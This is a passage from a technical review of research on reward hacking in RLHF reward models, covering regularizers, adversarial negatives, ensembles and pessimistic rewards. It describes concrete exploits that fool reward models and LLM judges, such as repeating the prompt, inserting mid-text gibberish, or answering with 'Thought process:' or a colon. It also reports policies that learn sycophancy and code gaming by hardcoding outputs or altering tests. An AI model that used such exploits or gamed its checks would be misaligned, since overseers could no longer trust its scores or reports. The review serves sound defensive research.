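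This penalty would suit a reward model because it increases when the model gives nonsense a high score, even if the nonsense is very rare. In the earlier example, ordinary responses score 0, one response in a million is nonsense that scores 10, and β = 0.5. Without the nonsense, β · log Z would be 0, but the nonsense raises Z to about 486 and the penalty to 3.1. Park's conservative critic for control has a term of the same form, a soft maximum over all actions minus the value of the recorded ones.

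But nobody can sum over all possible texts, and sampling would find the nonsense only once in a million tries. So Yang and colleagues relaxed the link between the reward and its optimal policy by replacing π* with the language head, which shares hidden states with the reward head but has its own output weights. The reward no longer determines the probabilities in the text loss. If the reward head gives the nonsense a score of 10, the language head's predictions for the chosen responses stay the same, and so does the loss. GRM therefore has no built-in defense against an adversarial policy, only the indirect effect of requiring the hidden states to stay useful for predicting text.

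Two further experiments support the feature-distortion account. Yang and colleagues tested a penalty that acts directly on the reward, raising the scores of chosen responses and leaving out Z. It made little difference with 400,000 comparisons and none overall with 40,000. This isn't a fair test of the adversarial idea, because Z is the part that penalizes high scores elsewhere. They also replaced the chosen responses in the text loss with ordinary pretraining text from the web, papers and books. With 400,000 comparisons this worked as well as the original, and with 40,000 it kept about half of the gain on one unfamiliar test and nearly all of it on another. Reduced feature distortion would explain why pretraining text helps, but nothing in the adversarial derivation would.

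### Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons

The main experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model, and comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection. Unfamiliar prompts and responses came from HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from a dataset of human judgments of answers to the MT-Bench questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for training only the head on frozen features, ordinary fine-tuning, and GRM with the SFT loss.

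| Comparisons | Method | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
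| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, ordinary fine-tuning did better than frozen features on familiar data but worse on HHH-Alignment, as we would expect if fine-tuning distorted the features. There was no such difference on MT-Bench, and with more data ordinary fine-tuning did better on every dataset. The direct evidence for distortion is therefore a 3.7-point gap on one dataset. There is much stronger evidence that the text loss helps. Even with 400,000 comparisons, it added 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment, compared with 1.1 on familiar data.

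The gains on RewardBench, a broader benchmark for reward models, were larger with less training data. When Yang and colleagues cut the training set for Mistral 7B from 400,000 comparisons to 40,000, the ordinary reward model fell from 76.3 to 68.2, while GRM with a linear head fell only from 79.5 to 78.3. Most of that ten-point lead came from reasoning questions, where GRM scored 82.5 and the ordinary model 57.9. On tricky chat questions, probably the category closest to reward hacking, GRM scored 52.4 and the ordinary model 50.7. The reasoning score also seems easy to raise, since label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, brought it to 79.7.

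At 2B parameters and 400,000 comparisons, an ensemble of three separately trained reward models scored 71.0. GRM scored 71.5 with a linear head and 70.8 with its default head. The tables give no error bars, so this is a tie, though GRM needs only one model instead of three. The largest run, on Llama 3 8B, scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an earlier reward model built from the same base model and data.

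### What happened under optimization

Yang and colleagues also repeated the gold-reward experiment of Gao and colleagues, using a 7B gold model to label 20,000 comparisons for training the proxies. In best-of-n with up to 405 samples, the gold reward of the responses GRM chose kept rising. With 7B proxies, it reached about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. In PPO with no KL penalty, the gold scores of the other methods began to fall early, while GRM's kept rising. When Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, most of the baselines overoptimized more severely, but GRM still peaked above 1.0 without a significant decline. GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred the policy trained with GRM to the one trained with the ordinary reward model, by 68% to 27% with 2B reward models and 73% to 21% with 7B ones.

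These results are good, but the 7B comparison may be biased because the gold model and the 7B proxies both descend from Mistral 7B Instruct. A regularizer that keeps a proxy close to its base model may also keep it close to the gold model, whether or not that brings it closer to human judgment. The 2B proxies came from Gemma, so their results don't have this problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they had no human labels for these tests, that random flips may not resemble human mistakes, and that they couldn't test models above 10 billion parameters.

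A later rerun was less favorable to GRM. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GRM as a baseline with the same source of comparisons, policy model and gold model. Under PPO, GRM's gold score rose quickly and then fell. In best-of-n with the 2B proxy, it rose slowly and leveled off. They then trained the proxies on a different dataset, so that the prompts used in optimization were unfamiliar. At 2B, GRM's gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n as n grew. At 7B, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed clear hacking.

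Zhang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, describe GRM as unstable and sensitive to α, the weight on its text loss. Yang and colleagues also found α to be the most important setting, with 0.1 already too high. Poor tuning could therefore explain some of the disagreement. This sensitivity would still be a weakness in practice, because a developer has no gold reward to tune against.

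The rival method keeps GRM's shared hidden states but replaces the language head with one that predicts ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Its gold score rose steadily in the same tests, but it also had rating data that GRM lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that attributes are a better regularizer than text. A generative reward model needs no new head because it produces its judgment as text. In the PPO test in *GRAM* (2025), the gold score for such a model kept rising while those of the baselines fell early in training.

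### The spread of hidden-state norms

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, blame a more specific change in the hidden states. With a linear head, the score is

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where w is the head's weight vector, h is the hidden state, ‖·‖ is a vector's length or norm, and ψ is the angle between the two. Hong and colleagues found that ‖w‖ stayed near its starting value of 1 during training, so the ever wider gaps that the Bradley-Terry loss favors had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses grew and became more variable, with a long tail of large values.

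A hidden state with a large norm can produce a high score even when it is poorly aligned with the weight vector w. With ‖w‖ = 1, a response with ‖h‖ = 50 and cos ψ = 0.1 scores 5, while one with ‖h‖ = 8 and cos ψ = 0.5 scores 4. If unfamiliar responses have unusual norms, their scores will be unreliable.

The proposed fix, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR), adds the squared average of all scores in a training batch:

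loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)²

Suppose a batch has two pairs, one with scores of 3 (chosen) and 1 (rejected), the other with 9 and −1. The average is 3 and the penalty before weighting is 9. Subtracting 3 from every score gives 0 and −2, then 6 and −4. The penalty is now zero, but the gap in the second pair is still 10.

Hong and colleagues describe BSR as a penalty on outliers, but the gradient they print is for a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. That gradient would push the 9 down three times as hard as the 3 and pull the −1 up, whereas the formula above pushes all four scores down equally. Moving every score by the same amount changes neither the Bradley-Terry loss nor the policy gradient once the baseline is subtracted, so any benefit has to come through the hidden states. Centering the scores could plausibly help by letting the network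 separate responses using shorter hidden states, though it doesn't force the network to do so. When ‖w‖ = 1, a score can't be larger than the hidden state's norm, so scores of 9 and 7 need norms of at least 9 and 7, while scores of 1 and −1 have the same gap and need norms of only 1.

The measured norms do vary less with BSR, and they are similar on familiar and unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions they use. For an ordinary 8B reward model, it was 23 on the training data and 34 on a benchmark. With BSR, it was 33 to 34 on both. This fits the idea that ordinary training compresses the features to fit the training comparisons.

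Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons between responses from 17 language models, labeled by a gold reward model, then tested them on new prompts, new responding models or both. The ordinary reward model's rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. BSR agreed best with the gold scores in every condition. A loss that widens the gaps between scores even more did worse than the ordinary one, as the norm theory predicts, but a loss that normalizes away the size of the scores also did worse, and in every condition. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and should be restrained only gently. A simpler explanation, that BSR works for some reason other than the spread of norms, also fits the result.

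They then trained policies with RLOO, a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The gold score stalled in the second half of training with an ordinary 3B reward model but kept rising with BSR.

The 8B experiment used RM-Bench, which includes hard and easy pairs. In hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style, while in easy pairs, style favors the better response. With λ = 0.001, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.1% on hard pairs and fell from 88.4% to 85.0% on easy ones. With λ = 0.01, it was 55.7% on hard pairs and 81.9% on easy ones. Overall accuracy stayed at about 70%. So BSR seems to make the reward depend less on style, without making it more accurate on average. That can still help a policy, since style is easy to exploit. Hong and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that accuracy on hard pairs predicts policy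 quality much better than accuracy on easy pairs does.

The policy trained against the reward model with λ = 0.001 wrote much shorter responses than the one trained against the ordinary reward model, with an average length of 1,337 against 2,180. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares responses and win rates are corrected for length, was 9.02% against 8.41%. The 7% increase reported in the paper's abstract is relative. The ordinary reward model was another team's published checkpoint, so differences in training could have contributed to these results. That explanation is less likely, though, because BSR with λ = 0.0001 had an accuracy of 47.9% on hard pairs, almost the same as the checkpoint's.

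Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar penalty in *BaseReward*, on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, while training a reward model for images and text. Benchmark results generally declined as the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 0.1, and they dropped it. This penalty is stricter than BSR. In the batch above, it would require each pair's scores to center on zero, so two excellent responses to one prompt could not both score above two poor responses to another. They also used weights well above 0.001 and judged the penalty by benchmarks, without training a policy, so their result is a reason for caution about such penalties more than a failed replication.

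### Common ground with control

GRM and BSR seem to belong with dropout and weight decay, the general regularizers that were competitive with smoothness penalties in the control study by Orsini and colleagues. Both methods limit how freely a network can fit a modest set of examples, and GRM helped most where overfitting was most likely, as regularization did in control. Neither method needs a distance between responses or a small step from one text to another, so both can be applied even though text is discrete.

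GRM relies on pretraining, which a discriminator that starts from random weights doesn't have. The text loss can only preserve what the base model has learned, and it favors whatever helps predict text, which isn't always what makes a response good. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the policy trained with GRM was asked which singer of the Eagles created Mission Records. It named Don Henley and added that the label had signed Fleetwood Mac and Bon Jovi, whose records came out on other labels. GRM prevented the collapse seen in the policy trained with the minimum score of an ensemble, which repeated a few unrelated words, but it didn't prevent the false claim.

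The text loss also adds no new judgments about quality. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) criticizes hidden-state regularization for this, since the reward model still learns from labels on whole responses.

It is unclear whether larger base models will need less protection. In the rerun of GRM on unfamiliar prompts, the ordinary 7B reward model showed no clear hacking, which suggests that better features are harder to damage. But Hong and colleagues found that BSR's advantage over ordinary training grew with model size in both model families they tested. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters.

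## The case for training on adversarially generated responses

Adversarial negatives are bad responses that the reward model currently scores highly, so training on them adds information about which unfamiliar responses are bad. Protecting the model's hidden states adds no such information. In adversarial imitation learning, the policy produces these responses as it trains, but the developers of a frozen reward model have to find them before the policy does.

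Random sampling is a poor way to find bad responses that the reward model scores highly. In the earlier example of one nonsense response in a million, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has only about an 18% chance of including the nonsense. But a single example has a strong effect on training. If the nonsense scores 10 and the preferred response scores 0, the Bradley-Terry loss is 10, and the training step pushes the scores apart twice as hard as it would if they were equal.

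### How Adv-RM searches for failures

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to do the searching. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂, both rescaled so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy could simply earn reward for responses on which the two models disagree. But two models can also disagree about exactly how good an excellent response is, so Bukharin and colleagues gave them unequal weights:

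attack reward = R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for an ordinary model's responses to the same prompt. A response below the threshold gets a large deduction instead. The weight λ was between 8 and 12.

Suppose λ is 10 and the threshold is 0. One response scores 6 on the target and 3 on the second model, R₂, while another scores 0.5 and −2. The first response has the larger disagreement, 3 compared with 2.5, although both models rate it far above average. Its attack reward is −24, compared with 20.5 for the second response. With λ this large, the attacker is mostly looking for the responses that R₂ scores lowest among those the target scores above average.

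Bukharin and colleagues train the attacker with RLOO and collect its responses throughout the run. They keep a response if it is above the threshold and its weighted difference, R₁ − λR₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. They pair each one, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that the target scores above average for that prompt, and nobody checks the label. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch on all the data, and repeat the attack. They stop after two rounds because the attack no longer works.

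The attack depended heavily on the unequal weights. In a gold-reward experiment, Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The full method succeeded on 93% of training prompts, compared with 73% without the filter, 16% with equal weights, and 0% without the threshold.

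### Flaws in leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. Four annotators compared 50 pairs for each attack method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the annotators preferred the response that the targeted model had scored lower.

| Target | Adv-RM | Policy overtrained on the target | Synonym replacement |
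| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% |

Each model had its own crude flaws. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation.

Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. The design partly explains this, because the 70B model served as R₂ in the attacks on the other two, so the attacker lost reward for any response that also fooled it. But the attacks on the 70B model used a different, in-house model as R₂, and they still failed on the 340B model. If flaws are this specific, a shared library of bad responses won't protect every reward model, and a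 newly trained one may have flaws that its predecessor lacked, which would explain why one round wasn't enough.

### Training a policy on the repaired reward

Bukharin and colleagues trained new 8B reward models rather than repairing those three. They used a public set of comparisons, with and without the adversarial pairs, and trained policies against the resulting models with RLOO. With the adversarial pairs, the policy kept improving over its starting point for two to three times as many steps, as judged by two language models and a separate reward model. In the gold-reward version, the policy's best score was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, and the main benefit was that the score didn't fall afterwards.

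The overall RewardBench score rose only slightly, from 83.3 to 84.0, with the largest gain, 2.9 points, on tricky chat questions. One would expect a small overall gain if the added pairs correct scores for responses that ordinary test sets hardly ever contain.

Most of the extra compute goes to training the attackers. An ordinary run took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round adds 192 for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. Generating more pairs from each attacker wouldn't make better use of that compute, because the final policy got worse beyond about 1,000 added pairs. Bukharin and colleagues suggest this is probably because the attacker's responses are too similar and the reward model overfits to them.

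### Whether disagreement means low quality

Adv-RM labels a response as bad because two reward models disagree about it, which assumes that disagreement indicates low quality. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in the gold-reward setup, where the two models had trained on the same comparisons in different random orders. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 on the attacker's responses but only −0.05 on ordinary responses, where disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. They conclude that disagreement works well for finding negatives but poorly as a penalty applied to every response during policy training.

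The second correlation is less general than it looks, because most of the variation in disagreement among the attacker's responses probably came from R₂. Their target scores were similar to those of ordinary responses, and the attacker had searched for low values of R₂. If so, the correlation mainly shows that R₂ was accurate on responses that R₁ had scored too high. It also leaves about half of the variation in gold scores unexplained. By human judgment, which is a more direct check, about a fifth of the attacks on the 340B model failed, and pairs like those would put wrong or meaningless labels into the training data.

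Errors that both models share are a bigger problem. Suppose annotators tended to reward flattery, and both models learned to score it at 3. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward for a flattering response is −27, so the search steers away from the shared error. Training the second model with a different random seed won't help, because the bias is in the comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss bad responses that every reward model scores highly.

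In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Adv-RM on errors of this kind, including sycophancy, measured by how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming, where the model hardcodes the expected outputs or alters the tests instead of solving the problem. Their own method trains a policy, the Hacker, to exploit a frozen reward model, while a classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's hidden states. During ordinary RLHF, the Auditor then estimates the probability that each response is genuine, and the policy's reward shrinks as that probability falls. They also retrained a reward model on the Hacker's responses without using the Auditor. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

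| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| PPO, reward reduced by the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed a good part of the damage even here. Beigi and colleagues plausibly attribute the rest to biases that its two reward models share, but better negatives closed only about four points of the gap, and the Auditor accounts for the remainder. The Auditor's advantage more likely comes from how it learned than from its checking every response. It learned over many updates against a Hacker trained to evade it, with good examples that Beigi and colleagues had validated against the true measure for each task. They describe retraining as a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around,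 whereas the Auditor checks every response, but a retrained reward model scores every response too, and the Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, so the researchers selected as negatives only those that scored higher than the preferred response and moved the hidden state in a different direction from the one that separates preferred from rejected responses. When they used all of the Hacker's responses as negatives instead, sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 40.3% and code gaming from 18.4% to 27.9%.

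### Negatives that need no attacker

A developer can also build negatives whose labels don't depend on a second reward model. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reuses responses that people have already compared. It targets artifacts, which are features such as length, bold type or a stock opening that can predict the annotator's choice but have nothing to do with the prompt. If 80% of preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens.

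RRM pairs each response with responses to other prompts. The one that answers the prompt wins, even if it lost its original comparison, and two responses to other prompts tie. A long, well-formatted answer to the wrong question loses to a short answer to the right one, so length and formatting stop predicting the winner. These pairings give 14 new examples for each original one. Liu, Xiong and colleagues took a random half of the new examples and, from that half, kept those that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong, which increased the dataset from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

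The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. It gained 14 points on tricky chat questions but lost 4 points on reasoning. For policies trained with DPO on each reward model's choices, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average response shrank from 2,416 characters to 1,723. Much of this improvement may come from correcting for length alone, since ODIN, an earlier method that only separates length from quality, reached a win rate of 48.3%.

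To test a different artifact, Liu, Xiong and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred responses in the training data. In best-of-n selection, the ordinary reward model then favored responses with that opening much more than RRM did. However, RRM can correct only for artifacts that occur in the data. Text with gibberish in the middle presumably doesn't, so someone has to generate it first. In the policy-gradient tests by Bukharin and colleagues, RRM was a strong baseline, but training was more stable with Adv-RM. A developer could use both.

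Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate new failures without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. They start from a policy trained on flipped preferences, which tends to write bad responses. At each step, they take the policy's most likely next tokens and pick the one with the highest combination of reward and fluency. The result should be a bad response with a high score. They also do the reverse, steering a well-behaved policy toward good responses with low scores, a kind of failure Adv-RM doesn't look for.

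This added only 10% to the training data, while RRM made the same datasets eight times as large. The new reward model was more robust on average to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capitalized words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another, a difference of only three and nine of the 512 test pairs in each. The labels are again the weak point, because the method assumes that everything the badly trained policy writes is bad.

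Other work changes existing responses. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create pairs that differ in one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and pairs labeled as ties that differ mostly in superficial features. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained on adversarially trained reward models drift less and win more comparisons.

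### Judges that accept a colon

Negatives are easiest to produce when developers already know what the failure looks like. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found one such failure by accident while training a policy with a language model as the judge. The judge was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and labeled the response correct or incorrect. The run collapsed, and the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of phrases such as "Thought process:", which the judge labeled correct.

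Other judges had the same flaw. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 91% of the time. GPT-4o accepted a single colon 24% of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." 54% of the time. Larger judges weren't reliably safer, since the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models accepted such responses more often than the 7B and 14B models did.

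To fix this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing training set of 160,000 examples, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. A typical one states that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average. They labeled all of these sentences as incorrect, added them to the original data, and trained a 7B judge. Across five benchmarks and ten test phrases, the judge wrongly accepted 0.1% of responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. None of the test phrases had appeared in training, and some were only a punctuation mark or a blank space, so the judge had generalized beyond the sentences it was trained on.

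The right comparison, though, is with a judge trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples. It accepted 1.1% on average and 11.5% in the worst case. So ordinary training on the task removed most of the flaw, and the negatives removed most of what was left. Adding the negatives barely changed agreement with human judgments, which was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them on a scale that corrects for chance. But testing on ten fixed phrases is much weaker than testing against a policy that can search for new ones.

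### Training the policy and reward model against each other

Adv-RM stops when its attacker no longer succeeds. The final policy could still exploit the reward model, because the attacker uses only one kind of search, which relies on one other model, while the policy searches differently and for longer. Developers can instead keep updating the reward model on the policy's current responses, as adversarial imitation learning does.

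In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small student model to imitate GPT-5-Chat. The student trains with GRPO on scores from a discriminator, which is updated as the student changes. The discriminator's Bradley-Terry loss treats GPT-5-Chat's response as preferred and the student's as rejected. For comparison, they trained a discriminator on the responses of a fixed student, froze it, and then trained a student against it. That student began to hack the frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With the updated discriminator, they saw no sign of hacking for the rest of training. A full run took about 2,400 steps, including a warmup.

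This is the closest text counterpart to the adversarial imitation experiments, and it uses policy gradient on discrete tokens. It suggests that fresh negatives can keep a reward usable without a smoothness penalty. These negatives come from the current policy, so no separate attacker has to find them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found that penalties written during training still helped after they had retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had discovered, which adds a reason to doubt one-off repairs.

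The two models have to stay evenly matched, however. If the discriminator can tell every student response from the teacher's, its scores give the student little guidance. Chi and colleagues' 7B student scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 without the discriminator's warmup, slightly below the 49.2 it scored by copying the teacher's responses. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to accompany music with chords, uses the same reward as adversarial imitation, −log(1 − D), and pauses the discriminator's updates whenever the discriminator gets too far ahead of the policy.

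Labeling the generated responses is a harder problem. In distillation, the teacher's response is preferred by definition, which works as long as the student is worse than the teacher. But a policy trained on human preferences is supposed to become better than the responses in its data, and once it does, labeling everything it writes as rejected would punish improvement.

A program can label responses to math problems. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a policy and a reward model together at every step. The positive example is one of the policy's own responses that a rule-based checker accepts. When this checker accepts an answer, it is right 96% of the time, but it rejects more than a third of correct answers. Another language model creates the negative example by rewriting the correct solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is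 wrong.

The experiment started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had an average accuracy of about 55% on five benchmarks. With a frozen reward model, the policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps and its accuracy collapsed. The paper gives the final average as 38.9%, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%. With the updated reward model, the policy's average accuracy reached 58.0%. The updated reward model's test accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout, almost the same as the frozen one's, so test accuracy did not show which would fail.

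Unlike the negatives in Adv-RM and in the work by Chi and colleagues, these were not the policy's own exploits. Perhaps the reward model only needs to keep changing on correctly labeled data, so that no exploit gets high reward for long. But using the checker alone as the reward gave 57.5%, only half a point less. The method needs a good checker for its labels, and having one leaves little need for a learned reward model.

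*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) avoids labeling individual responses. It fine-tunes the reward model to fit the human comparisons while minimizing the score, relative to a reference policy, of the responses the model picks by best-of-n selection. This keeps an adversary in training, which Yang and colleagues gave up when they replaced the optimal policy with a language head. The method also resembles CLARE, which lowers the reward for whatever the policy does in simulation. The comparisons have to keep the scores of good responses from falling too, and they can do so only for responses similar enough to the ones people compared.

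## The case for penalizing responses unlike the training data

Adversarial negatives correct only the errors that someone finds. The case for penalizing unfamiliar responses assumes that no search will find them all, because a policy can write far more kinds of text than anyone can compare or attack. If a reward model will always be wrong somewhere outside its training data, developers can at least limit what the policy gains from those errors by giving less weight to scores that the reward model has little basis for.

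The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy can't try an action to check its estimated value. CLARE applied it to simulated robots, using the uncertainty of a dynamics model. For text, the uncertainty has to come from the reward model instead.

### What pessimism guarantees

Suppose a reward model's score r(y) is never further from the true quality of a response y than a known margin u(y), which is small for familiar responses and large for unfamiliar ones. An optimizer picks the response with the highest score. Compared with any other response y, the pick can fall short in true quality by up to

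u(y) + u(pick)

The second term causes the trouble, because the optimizer searches for high scores and large margins leave room for them. If it maximizes the pessimistic reward r − u instead, the pick can fall short of y by at most

2 · u(y)

The pessimistic optimizer's guarantee does not depend on the margin of the response it picks. Suppose a familiar response has a true quality of 3 and a margin of 0.2. The pessimistic optimizer is then guaranteed to pick a response with a quality of at least 2.6. The ordinary optimizer might pick a response with a margin of 5, whose quality could be as low as −2.2.

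Pessimism also undervalues unfamiliar responses that are excellent. That mistake can make the policy miss an improvement, whereas if the reward model overrates a bad response that the policy produces, training makes that response more common. A penalty also needs no new labels, and it applies to whatever the policy writes during training.

Nobody knows the true margin for text, so the guarantee depends on a developer's estimate of it and fails wherever that estimate is too small.

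### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

The usual estimate comes from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The training data push the models toward similar scores on-support, while off-support their scores can diverge. Developers then replace the single score with the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance, or the minimum. Here are three responses to the same prompt, each scored by three models:

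| Response | Scores | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.9 |
| B | 4.0, 1.0, 3.0 | 2.67 | 1.14 | 1.0 |
| C | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.9 |

B has a higher mean than A, but the models give it different scores, and both conservative rules rank A first, though the variance penalty does so only with λ = 0.5 and not with λ = 0.1. Suppose that C is worthless and all three models overrate it in the same way. No penalty lowers C's score much, and C ranks first under every rule.

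The scores also need a common zero point, which comparisons don't supply. Adding 3 to all of the second model's scores would fit the comparisons equally well. A would then have scores of 2.0, 5.1 and 1.9, and B would have 4.0, 4.0 and 3.0. Each model still ranks the responses as before, but the mean minus the standard deviation is now 1.18 for A and 3.09 for B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. *BaseReward* later dropped the same kind of penalty because it didn't help on benchmarks. In an ensemble, however, the penalty serves to align the models' zero points, which benchmarks of single models can't measure.

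### Early tests of ensembles

The first results were discouraging. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should label next. One method chose the pairs on which the models' predicted preferences varied most. If that variation reflected a lack of knowledge, labeling those pairs should have improved the reward model more than labeling random ones, but it gave no significant improvement over random selection. Even on a synthetic dataset with a known amount of noise in the choices, the ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly correlated with what it was supposed to measure. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they shared a pretrained base. The study trained no policy, so its results concern the quality of the uncertainty estimates, not reward hacking.

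Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more successful. They repeated the gold-reward experiment with ensembles of five proxies, each with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. The proxies shared a base model and training data, and differed only in the head's starting weights and the order of the examples. In some runs, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

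The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 samples. All the ensemble rules, including the plain mean, improved the final gold score over that of a single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the mean still led to overoptimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In PPO without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did noticeably lower the score.

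Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the five models disagreed during PPO. With flipped labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This is good evidence for the basic idea, because the policy moved toward responses on which the models disagreed, and the penalty largely prevented that.

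Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about shared pretrained bases, using human preferences instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar test data, the 25 were nearly interchangeable. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. They agreed even less during RLHF.

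More varied ensembles worked better. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, an ensemble drawn from five pretraining runs beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. Both ensembles used the plain mean of their members' scores, which usually did as well as the conservative rules or slightly better. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from averaging over different errors and much less from penalizing uncertainty.

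The ensembles still failed when all their members shared an error. After PPO against an ensemble trained for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries and the passages they copied from the source both doubled in length. When rewarded for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as they did with response C.

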